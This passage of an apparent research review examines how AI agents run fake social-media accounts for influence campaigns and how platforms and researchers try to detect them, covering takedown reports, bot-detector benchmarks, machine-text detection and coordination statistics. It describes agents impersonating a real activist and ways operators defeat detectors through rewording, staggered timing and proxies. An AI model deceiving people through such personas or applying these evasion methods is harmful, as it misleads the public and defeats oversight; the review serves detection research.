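| Fake local news sites | Anthropic | About 70 sites, 70 paired X accounts and 250 commenters | Near-identical articles within three minutes; shared deployment | Little |
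| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 X accounts | Unspecified internal detections; the operator's software and documents | Unverified |

Meta is vaguer than the AI companies about how it identifies networks. It found the Iranian accounts through "an internal investigation" and reports links to people in Iran, but doesn't describe those links. Operators can read these reports too, which is a sensible reason to be vague, but outsiders are left unable to judge how strong the evidence is.

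### Did agents run the networks?

In September, The New York Times reported that agents had built and run influence networks for state-backed groups in Iran and China and for two private Israeli firms. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of the investigation, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages. The models were freely available, as The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) also reports, so possibly no AI company saw the prompts.

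Meta's August report gives a different impression of what is probably the same network. Meta put the network's following at 79,400, and Haberler's *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti* (2026), a Turkish summary of the Times story, gives 80,000 for the Iran-linked accounts in the first half of 2026. Meta's description could almost date from before language models. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme pages and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them. Meta mentions that some of the content was AI-generated but doesn't mention agents, and a handful of people could run the 35 accounts by hand.

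Meta found generative AI in every coordinated network it disrupted and described in the report, and it describes some automation. The Israeli network in the table connected its accounts to an AI company's model through a programming interface and mass-produced relevant comments to make its main accounts look popular. But Meta wrote that it had not yet seen agentic AI "deployed extensively at scale" by hostile groups. Two Six Technologies, a US national security contractor, likewise found little use of agents to create accounts.

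IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group. The Times reported that it operated about 1,000 AI-powered accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's election. Co-founder Maor Sellek replied that IntelEye doesn't run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, in this case DeepSeek's. He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them over to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and the agents' comments weren't very successful at boosting engagement.

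IntelEye and the Times disagree about the purpose of the accounts, but both say that agents ran them. The evidence that agents create accounts is considerably weaker. Sellek says the agents didn't open these ones, which makes commercial sense, because an operator who can buy accounts has little reason to make an agent struggle through sign-up checks. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they were old enough to look established. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested also needed a good deal of help to set up email.

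One of Anthropic's cases comes closer to an undisclosed agent with a persona than any of the networks in the table. People whom Anthropic linked to the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an agent platform named "Viktor". They had the agent clone a real activist's Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and they told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realize they were talking to an agent. Long-term memory files with banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. A committee of people still approved material, and reviewers passed corrections up to managers.

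Most of the other automation in these reports is simpler. The French agency's program sent Claude prompts that specified a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. In a system like this, ordinary software determines the next step and the model only writes the text, whereas in an agent the model chooses the actions. This difference affects how the system can respond when somebody challenges it or a platform blocks it. Platforms find it very hard to tell the two apart, because both produce a steady stream of fluent posts from accounts behind proxies.

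This may be why Meta and the Times described what was probably the same Iranian network so differently. Meta's records include network addresses and posts, which don't show whether a model or a person decided to write a comment. US intelligence agencies may have evidence from the operators' own systems that does. Any such evidence isn't public, so the claim that agents handled every stage of the Iranian campaign depends on statements from officials.

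### Outside tests of enforcement

A company's count of fake accounts includes only the ones it caught. Outsiders can get some idea of how many it misses by buying or setting up fake accounts and seeing how many stay active.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, pays commercial sellers for fake likes, views, comments and followers, then checks weeks later how many are still online. It also reports some of the accounts responsible to see whether the platforms act. For its 2019 report, *Falling Behind*, the centre spent €300 on more than 54,000 fake interactions on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. About four in five were still online after four weeks, and more than 95% of the accounts it reported to the platforms were still active three weeks later.

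The centre has since extended its purchases to seven platforms. The 2019 figures are too old to show how well platforms enforce their rules now, but the method is good because the researchers know for certain which engagement is fake. It mostly tests the cheap end of the market, though, and an account rented out to like thousands of posts behaves quite differently from an agent that argues in one forum for weeks.

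In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues tried to publish a harmless test post from an automated account on each of eight platforms, including X, Reddit, TikTok and LinkedIn, and eventually succeeded on all of them. Meta's platforms were the hardest to get past, suspending several accounts before one managed to post. The experiment shows that bots can pass sign-up checks, but not that they could last for months, because a single harmless post gives a platform very little to detect. It also covers a case the takedown reports leave out, since each bot acted alone and a search for coordinated networks would have missed it.

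### What the companies leave out

Meta concludes from its 2026 cases that behavioural detection remains effective against AI-enabled operations, because it used behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis to find the networks it disrupted. This reasoning is circular, since a network that Meta's methods can't detect never becomes a case. Nobody can calculate recall from these reports or from the four cases on software projects.

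The case studies don't give a false positive rate either. X's 200,000 accounts may all have belonged to a bot farm, but nobody outside X can check more than the small fraction that Linvill traced. People a platform bans by mistake also don't appear in its report of a successful operation.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that it picked the most notable and novel ones and that they aren't typical misuse. Novel cases are useful to investigators, but counting them would probably overstate how common agents are. Even a count of all the operations Anthropic disrupted would leave out everyone who uses a downloaded model.

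Even a successful takedown may leave the operator unknown. Shortly before Israel's October election, Turgeman (2026) reported in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* that police had taken down two domestic networks but admitted they could identify only a fraction of the people behind the manipulation.

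## Tests of detectors that judge one account at a time

Takedown reports leave out the accounts that a company missed. Detector tests can include them, because researchers label accounts as bots or humans beforehand and count how many the detector gets right. The detectors in this section score each account separately, so in principle they could catch an agent that belongs to no network. In 2026 one detector classified about 98% of accounts correctly and several others about 70%, and much of the gap comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

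### How a detector is built

Researchers first need labelled accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) report that the labels often come from people who look through profiles and decide which accounts are bots. Other researchers buy fake followers or apply a rule, such as labelling every account that links to a blacklisted website as a bot.

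Software then turns each account into numbers, called features, which can cover:

- the profile, such as the account's age and its number of followers
- timing, such as posts per day and the gaps between them
- text, such as vocabulary, sentiment and links
- the follower network, meaning who follows or replies to whom

Researchers fit a classifier to one part of the data, the training set, to find combinations of features that separate bots from humans. The classifier then scores any new account. Researchers measure its performance on accounts they kept out of the training set.

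According to Ferrara's review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023), the earliest detectors used rules of thumb instead of a classifier: bots post very often, repeat themselves, and follow many accounts that don't follow them back. Operators could get around these rules by making their bots behave more like people.

Botometer, the best-known feature-based detector, calculates more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account and returns a score from 0 to 5. An agent that keeps up a persona would have a complete profile, a plausible posting rate and a normal mix of posts and replies. The most useful clue for Botometer would probably be the regular timing of the agent's scheduled posts, but replies disrupt that pattern, and the features may not record the gaps between posts finely enough.

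Detectors that use graph neural networks also consider the accounts linked to the one being judged. The detector represents each account as a list of numbers, then repeatedly mixes in the numbers of linked accounts, with separate weights for different kinds of link. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect its friends' friends. *TwiBot-22* (2022), a benchmark built for such detectors, compares 35 detection methods on nine datasets. These detectors work well when bots mostly follow one another. A lone agent that follows and answers humans would be linked to humans, which might make it look more human than its profile alone would. Many forums also have no follower lists, so a researcher would have to build the network from replies.

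The newest detectors have a language model read a description of the account. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that writes out the profile as text and uses a model to summarise the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose. A second stage trains a language model to classify the resulting text. This kind of detector would rely mostly on the persona, the part of an agent that its operator controls most easily.

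A persona can be too consistent, however. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) studied Chirper, a social network for AI accounts, and measured how much the keywords in each account's posts overlapped with those in its profile. The overlap was about 10% for human accounts and 33% for older bots on Twitter, and the Chirper accounts differed noticeably from both. An agent that rereads its profile before every post might well keep returning to the same subjects, but so might a human with one consuming hobby.

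### Problems that predate language models

Labels were unreliable well before ChatGPT. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which crowdworkers labelled social spambots with less than 24% accuracy. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. They also cite Gallwitz and a co-author, who checked popular datasets by hand and found many humans labelled as bots. When labels are wrong, the detector learns the mistakes during training, and the test then counts those mistakes as correct answers.

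Even with accurate labels, a detector may learn how researchers collected the accounts instead of what bots are like. Hays and colleagues tested this with deliberately simple rules. On cresci-2017, one of the most popular datasets, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, whose software contacted people who had tweeted about earthquakes.

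TwiBot-20, a larger dataset, had a similar shortcut. Classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best detector. The dataset's makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

These shortcuts do not carry over well to other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained a classifier on all but one of their datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten datasets. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, six of the ten results were between 52% and 57%. The three best, from 77% to 84%, came from datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. Feng (2021) had already found in *TwiBot-20* that existing detectors performed worse on new accounts than in their published results.

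### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a Twitter botnet that used ChatGPT. The researchers were able to find it because its software sometimes posted ChatGPT's refusals as tweets. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase common in such refusals, and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023.

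In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or retweeting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and those links led to a group of 1,140 accounts, named fox8 after one of the sites. The fox8 accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, followed one another and posted a human-looking mix of tweets, replies and retweets. Most of the accounts were over seven years old.

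Botometer's recall on fox8 was almost zero with the threshold at the midpoint of its scale. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, on bots that looked different. Yang and Menczer add that even experts couldn't easily tell whether the accounts were bots by inspecting them individually.

Yang and Menczer built the dataset fox8-23 by combining the accounts they found with 1,140 human accounts from four older collections. It is now a standard test for detectors of AI-driven accounts, but an imperfect one for agents. Yang and Menczer suspect that a fixed probabilistic program decided when each account posted and what kind of post it made, and that ChatGPT only supplied the text. They also warn that fox8 is probably "the tip of the iceberg", because other operators may be more careful, and filtering out ChatGPT's refusals takes only a simple keyword search.

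### Why TRACE-Bot scores 98%

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result on fox8-23. Its detector combines profile data, scores from two detectors of machine-generated text, and the order in which an account posts, replies and retweets. It measures how repetitive that order is by writing it as a string of letters and checking how much a standard compression program can shrink it. The detector classified 98.46% of test accounts correctly on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a dataset of simulated agents.

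TRACE-Bot's published rates for fox8-23 correspond to catching 225 of 228 bots and wrongly flagging 4 of 228 humans. These rates are very good, but on a site where 1% of accounts were agents, most of its flags would be wrong.

The bigger problem is the random split of each dataset, with 60% of accounts used for training and 20% for the test. All the fox8 bots appear to have had one operator, so TRACE-Bot was trained on hundreds of accounts from the same botnet it was tested on. This tests a skill that would be valuable to a platform that has found part of a botnet and wants to find the rest, but it gives little evidence of how well TRACE-Bot would detect an agent run by someone else.

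The paper's own breakdown shows that the detector needed only profile data to reach its full accuracy. With that data alone, it scored 98.46% on fox8-23, the same as the full version, and 99.00% on BotSim-24, higher than the full version. With only the order of an account's actions, it scored 88% on fox8-23 and 55% on BotSim-24.

Profiles may be so revealing because of when and how researchers collected them. Yang and Menczer chose human records for fox8-23 that date from years before ChatGPT, to be sure that no language model had written the humans' tweets, so the bots and humans also differ in date. Some of the bots opened their accounts in 2023, which none of the humans can have done. A classifier with access to creation dates and other profile fields could do well by distinguishing 2023 data from 2018 data.

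BotSim-24 has a different weakness, because a language model made up its bots' activity figures from statistics about real users. The dataset contains the activity of 1,907 real Reddit users on six news forums between June 2023 and June 2024, and of 1,000 accounts that GPT-4o-mini ran in a simulated copy of those forums. Its instructions were to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics while also discussing other news. Each bot had a persona, a memory and a goal, and the model chose which posts to answer, so these bots were closer to LLM agents than the fox8 accounts were. But TRACE-Bot may have learned to recognise the invented activity figures, and a deployed agent's figures would be real.

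Wang and colleagues list BotSim-24 as 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, almost exactly the reverse of its makers' count, so they may have swapped the labels. If they did, overall accuracy would be the same, but the error rates for bots and humans would be reversed.

The BotSim paper had tested 11 older detectors, also by training and testing them on parts of BotSim-24, and found accuracies from 51% to 90%. It concluded that methods that work on older bots do worse on its own. This is true of the detectors that use profiles or text, but the best graph detector, BotRGCN, scored 89.9% on BotSim-24 and 86.8% on TwiBot-20. Wang and colleagues got only 57% to 69% from three versions of BotRGCN on BotSim-24. Since two teams got such different results from similar detectors on the same dataset, a lead of one or two points in these comparisons means very little.

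### Tests on unfamiliar bots

Detectors on real sites face agents unlike those they trained on. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Individual Mimicry* by training ten existing detectors on TwiBot-22, which predates ChatGPT, and running them on several simulated networks of AI-driven bots. One was their own simulation, GraphMind, whose bots form a more realistic follower network. They combined 1,000 of these bots with 1,000 human accounts from TwiBot-20, so guessing would score 50%. The five graph detectors scored between 60% and 77%, and the five that used only profiles or text scored between 47% and 74%.

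The comparison with earlier simulations, on which the same detectors appeared to do better, is unreliable. The results that Bu and colleagues give for BotSim-24 are identical to those BotSim's makers had published for detectors trained on BotSim-24 itself. Detectors trained on TwiBot-22 would be very unlikely to match them to the decimal place. Several of the figures for GraphMind are also identical to those for EvoBot, another simulation.

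Three graph detectors scored 86% to 88% when Bu and colleagues removed the parts of GraphMind that make its network realistic, but 69% to 74% with those parts in place. This suggests that graph detectors had been catching simulated bots largely because the bots were so isolated. In the earlier simulations, fewer than 2% of pairs of accounts were connected by any chain of follows, while in a large human network, about 92% of pairs are within five steps of each other.

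In the EvoBot study, *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of text alone. They replaced the tweets of TwiBot-22 bots from before 2022 with AI-written ones and left everything else about the accounts unchanged. They then repeatedly trained the AI writer and a detector against each other. Over four rounds, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.85 to 0.55 despite the retraining.

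| Detector | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer | Labelled Twitter accounts from before ChatGPT | fox8 bots | Recall near zero |
| TRACE-Bot | 60% of fox8-23 | Another 20% of fox8-23 | 98% accuracy |
| TRACE-Bot | Part of BotSim-24 | Another part of BotSim-24 | 97.5% accuracy |
| 11 older detectors | Part of BotSim-24 | Another part of BotSim-24 | 51% to 90% accuracy |
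| Ten older detectors | TwiBot-22, as described | GraphMind bots and TwiBot-20 humans | 47% to 77% accuracy |

The most likely reason for the gap between 98% and about 70% is that TRACE-Bot was trained on accounts closely related to those it was tested on, while the detectors in the GraphMind test were not. Differences between the detectors may also contribute. Bu and colleagues didn't test TRACE-Bot on GraphMind, so it is unknown how far its score would fall there.

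Graph detectors also perform poorly when trained and tested on TwiBot-22 alone. BotSim reports accuracy of only 77% to 80% in that setting, with F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.58. A drop from there to about 70% is much smaller than a drop from 98%. Results in the wider literature are similarly split. A review by Xiong and colleagues of work from 2019 to 2024 found detection accuracy above 98% in some studies, while in others AI-enhanced bots evaded detectors up to 29.6% of the time.

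### How far simulated agents resemble real ones

Researchers simulate agents partly for ethical reasons, since releasing hundreds of disguised bots onto a live network would deceive people who hadn't agreed to take part. *BotVerse* (2026) presents its simulator, which draws on real data from the social network Bluesky, as a way to avoid this. A simulation also provides perfect labels, because the researchers know which accounts they made.

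Simulated agents are probably easier to catch than deployed ones in some ways. The human half of BotSim-24 consists of recorded activity, so no real user could reply to a bot or follow it. A deployed agent that writes well gets replies, which connect it to other accounts in the network. The simulated agents also use old or small models, which write less convincingly than those available to an operator in late 2026. BotSim-24 used GPT-4o-mini, EvoBot used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and GraphMind used small versions of Qwen3.

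In other ways, simulated agents are harder to catch than real ones. BotSim disguised its bots' activity figures, text and interactions to defeat known detectors. Real operators can be much sloppier, as fox8's was, and the matplotlib agent's website openly identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

A larger difference is the agents' purpose. Most simulated bots exist in groups of about a thousand, and those in BotSim take part in the same disinformation campaign. The agents that contributed to software projects in early 2026 mostly worked alone and had nothing to promote. A detector trained on political botnets might learn to rely on political content. None of the datasets in these tests covers a wiki or a code-hosting site.

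### Detecting machine-written posts

If profiles and networks are unreliable, the posts themselves might seem a better place to look. Many machine-text detectors use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Text from a model tends to stick to words that models consider likely, while people choose odd words more often. A simple detector runs the text through a model and calculates the average log-probability over its *n* words:

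score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word | the words before it)

Some detectors score a text, and a high score suggests that a machine wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT, one of the two text detectors inside TRACE-Bot, refines this score by comparing the words in the text with alternatives that a model might have chosen. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text.

Short posts are hard to classify because an average over few words is noisy. The noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of words, so the score of a 15-word post varies about four and a half times as much as that of a 300-word essay. Editing also makes human and AI text harder to tell apart. Rewriting parts of an AI draft by hand makes it less predictable, and running a person's own draft through a grammar checker makes it more predictable, so both can end up with scores between those typical of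 AI and human text.

Yang and Menczer averaged the scores from OpenAI's text classifier over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated bots from humans in the fox8-23 dataset, which gave an F1 score of 0.84. They then applied this method to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60 out of 100. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

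Newer detectors do much better on social media posts if they train on realistic examples. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues collected 73,521 messages by real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and had two open-weight models write counterparts in each user's style. The paper reports results as AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written message higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

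| What the detector judged | Existing detectors | Classifiers trained on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| One message, from the authors' own data | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| One message, from fox8-23 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| A whole account, from fox8-23 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The last column shows the classifiers built on pretrained language models, which did better than a simpler one that counted linguistic features. Their performance fell sharply when they judged single messages from fox8-23, a dataset they hadn't trained on. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages raised performance again, because random errors partly cancel out. Twenty messages per account were enough for an AUC of about 0.97.

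This is the strongest result so far on accounts from outside the training data, and it is encouraging for moderators of forums where users post often. The detector would help less with a contributor who has made only three short comments. On the paper's own data, the best classifier's AUC was 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. It was also lower for text from the larger of the two models, and only 0.73 for Chinese. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that fox8-23 contains bots from 2023 that are relatively easy to detect, so a detector that does well on it may perform poorly on current ones. They advise against using their classifiers for automatic bans.

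Even a perfect text detector couldn't prove that a machine runs an account, since many people write with AI help. Fox8-23 can't be used to measure how often a detector would wrongly flag these people, because its human tweets all predate ChatGPT. The 9,112 accounts in Yang and Menczer's search had all posted a phrase typical of ChatGPT, but about three-quarters of those sampled probably belonged to humans.

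### What a convincing test would need

Test data should be collected later than training data. Operators change models every few months, and a random split puts the same generation of agents in both sets. Qiao and colleagues come closest to this with the detector that reads account summaries. They trained it on 13 datasets, tested it on two collected later, and report consistent improvements over earlier detectors. But later data doesn't show whether a detector can identify autonomous agents if the accounts in it are still ordinary spambots.

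The agents in the test should also have different operators, models and frameworks from those in training. Putting all of one operator's accounts in either the training set or the test set would prevent the problem with fox8. At least some of the agents should have spent weeks on a live site, where people could answer them and moderators could remove them. Researchers could get such agents with reliable labels if operators volunteered them and the site agreed.

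The human accounts in a test should have been active on the same site in the same months as the agents. They should include the people a detector is most likely to mistake for agents, such as those who post all day, write in a second language or use AI to polish their posts. Otherwise the detector may only be separating accounts by age or by how often they post.

Tests also need to include far more humans. TRACE-Bot's test on fox8-23 included 228. Even if it had flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could have been as high as about 1.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A site with few agents would need a rate below 0.1% for most flags to be correct, and showing that a detector achieves this takes a test on about 3,000 humans with none of them flagged.

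## Statistical tests for accounts run by the same operator

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet partly through the links its accounts had in common. Much research on influence campaigns now similarly compares accounts with one another instead of scoring each separately. People who act independently rarely behave alike in detail, so an improbable similarity between two accounts suggests that something connects them, possibly a shared operator.

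### How the method works

Early tests each relied on one kind of similarity. SynchroTrap (2014) grouped accounts that post in synchrony, and Digital DNA (2016) wrote each account's activity as a string and looked for long stretches that accounts have in common, according to *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). Giglietto and colleagues (2020) looked for shared links on Facebook. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains that many unconnected accounts share the same link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of each other.

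Pacheco and colleagues turned these ideas into a general procedure:

1. Choose a trace that accounts with one operator would probably have in common, such as links, hashtags, reposts, images or posting times.
2. Count how often each account used each item, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate a similarity score for every pair of accounts.
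5. Discard pairs below a threshold. The remaining pairs form a network, and its connected groups are the suspected clusters.

For the weights, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use a standard formula, where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item:

weight = ln(1 + *N* / *n*)

Among 100,000 accounts, a link that half of them shared has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only ten shared has a weight of 9.2. Multiplying each count by its weight gives a list of numbers for each account. The cosine similarity of accounts *a* and *b* is then:

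similarity = Σ(*a*ⱼ × *b*ⱼ) / (√Σ*a*ⱼ² × √Σ*b*ⱼ²)

The score is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Each item's weight is squared in the numerator, so sharing the rare link adds about 70 times as much to the numerator as sharing the popular one.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applied the method to reposts, hashtags, links, words and images, and found 11 substantial clusters. The clusters contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any similarity to another account.

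### How often coincidences happen

Suppose that 10,000 links are circulating and each account shares any given link with a probability of 0.2%, which makes about 20 links per account. Two unrelated accounts would both share a given link with a probability of 4 in a million, so on average they would have 0.04 links in common. The chance of exactly five is:

P(5) = 0.04⁵ × e^(−0.04) / 5! ≈ 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰

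The probability that two unrelated accounts share five links by chance is just under one in a billion. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs, so about four pairs would be expected to do so. Requiring six shared links would reduce the expected number to 0.03, while requiring only four would raise it to about 500.

People share whatever is popular that day, and the busiest accounts share a lot of it, so unrelated accounts share the same links far more often than they would if they chose links at random. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair's similarity with what chance would produce, given how active the two accounts are and how popular each item is. In data from a Cuban influence operation, they found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. A fixed threshold would treat both pairs as equally suspicious, even though chance would produce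 a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

This refinement was tested on nine collections of Twitter accounts, each mixing accounts that the platform had attributed to a state's influence operation with ordinary ones. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It separated the accounts almost perfectly for a Venezuelan operation, but its AUC for one Iranian operation was 0.34, worse than guessing. Only about half of the operations' accounts were active enough for the method to score. Operation accounts made up about half of the accounts scored, a far higher share than an investigator would find on a real platform.

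### Two agents with nothing in common

Suppose one operator runs two accounts. One agent writes about local buses and the other about football, each in its own style. The accounts share no links, hashtags or reposts, so their cosine similarity is zero. Silva and colleagues' method would rate the pair as no more suspicious than two unrelated accounts.

A language model can produce this kind of variety with almost no effort, but agents that never discuss the same subject can't make an opinion look popular. An operator who wants a false majority therefore has to have them discuss the same subject at some point. The practical question is how similar their activity is when they do.

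### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and 21 co-authors made the best-known case that agents will weaken these tests in their article in the journal *Science* in January 2026. One of the co-authors, Filippo Menczer, also helped to write Pacheco and colleagues' founding paper and Silva and colleagues' refinement of it. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

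- keeps persistent identities and memories
- pursues shared objectives while varying tone and content
- adapts in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses
- needs very little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms.

They argue that existing tests look for accounts too similar to be independent, and that realistic profile pictures, local slang and irregular posting times would remove much of that similarity. The article presents no experiment on this point. It separates documented trends from projections in general terms, and its main claims divide roughly as follows:

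| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Language models write persuasive text at scale and have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Documented |
| Deepfakes appeared in 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented |
| The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes duplicate articles mainly for AI companies' web crawlers | Duplication documented, purpose inferred |
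| One operator could run thousands of AI personas | Projection, though IntelEye has since said that agents ran about 1,000 accounts |
| Swarms could run millions of small experiments and spread the most effective messages | Projection |
| Swarms could create a false consensus, drive critics out of public life and erode trust in elections | Projection, which the article calls conditional |

Few of the operations in company reports clearly meet all five parts of the definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes measuring each property by degree, since real campaigns may have only some of them. This seems sensible for the Iranian opposition group's "Viktor", which had a long-term memory but also a human committee that approved its material.

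Schroeder and colleagues' main technical defence is continuous monitoring for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits. They also suggest:

- optional "AI shields" that would label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm
- simulated swarms for testing detectors
- clearly labelled AI agents that would reply to manipulation
- an international observatory to pool evidence
- cutting off advertising revenue from swarm content.

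The monitoring would look for the same kind of similarity that they expect swarms to hide. They accept that attackers will adapt, and aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. This aim is reasonable because even an expensive swarm needs some coordination to be useful.

### Which traces remain

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that shared goals leave traces. It simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When the campaign agents didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their reposts were still of one another's content, although teammates made up only 18% of the other accounts. Telling them their teammates' names raised this to 96%. In a third version, where they met regularly to vote on strategy,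 it was 94%.

The campaign agents' posts were also unusually similar, with an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for ordinary agents. The similarity of their reposts was 0.28 to 0.35, compared with 0.11. However, all the agents used the same model, and nobody told the campaign agents to hide. The ordinary agents were also split between two political camps, so some of the difference may reflect agreement among the campaign agents rather than their shared instructions.

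A harder test inserted campaigns into real data. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They then added 5 to 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything to Telegram. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a fictional claim. Five tests looked for the campaign:

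| Similarity measured | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | Perfect | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | Posts include a link | Perfect | No link | No better than guessing |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42 to 0.54 |
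| Shared words and phrases | Reworded posts with distinctive names | 0.86 to 0.93 | Vague claims with no distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87 to 0.94 |

An operator can defeat the first three tests by giving a language model slightly different instructions and a different schedule. Meaning is much harder to disguise, because the channels have to make the same claim for the campaign to work. The test for similar meaning even caught campaigns that were half in Russian and half in English.

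The test did much worse when the campaign slowed down. Its AUC was 0.87 to 0.94, but the ten highest-scoring channels included at most one campaign channel. The rest were ordinary channels that resembled each other even more. A patient operator could therefore avoid this test too, but would have to push the message less often.

*TeleTwin* also casts doubt on simulation as a way to test detectors. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, the AUC for similar meaning fell to about 0.6, even for a campaign that the test had found perfectly in real data. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaign no longer stood out. Writing on real platforms could also become more alike as more people use AI to write. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to see how swarms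 behave. Several of them worked on a simulator that Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *IO Factory*, which has run with up to 100,000 agents, but the paper tests no detector on them.

On the live site Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early days. Li found 877 posts on which at least two of them had commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through the accounts in turn. A test for similar wording would have missed them, because their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts. Li notes that this variety could mean several operators or one who varied the instructions. The accounts later switched to posting in near-simultaneous batches, which eliminated the 12-second gap, and soon afterwards they effectively stopped posting.

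Timing is less reliable evidence of a shared operator when agents are common. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) counted 5,479 episodes on Moltbook in which at least five agents engaged with the same post within ten minutes. Unrelated agents can produce such bursts if they run the same software on the same default schedule. The paper's labels can't establish which bursts were deliberate, because they rely partly on Moltbook's own spam flags.

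Infrastructure may be the most durable evidence that agents share an operator, since varying an agent's prose doesn't change who pays for it. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which people use thousands of accounts to copy an AI company's model by collecting its answers. One company noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across such accounts. A test based on the content of their questions identified only 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, though at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were flagged correctly. Platforms could use similar infrastructure records to look for agents with one operator, but outside researchers can't see these records, and careful operators obscure some of them by using proxies and separate payment cards.

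### Fan clubs, protests and other real groups

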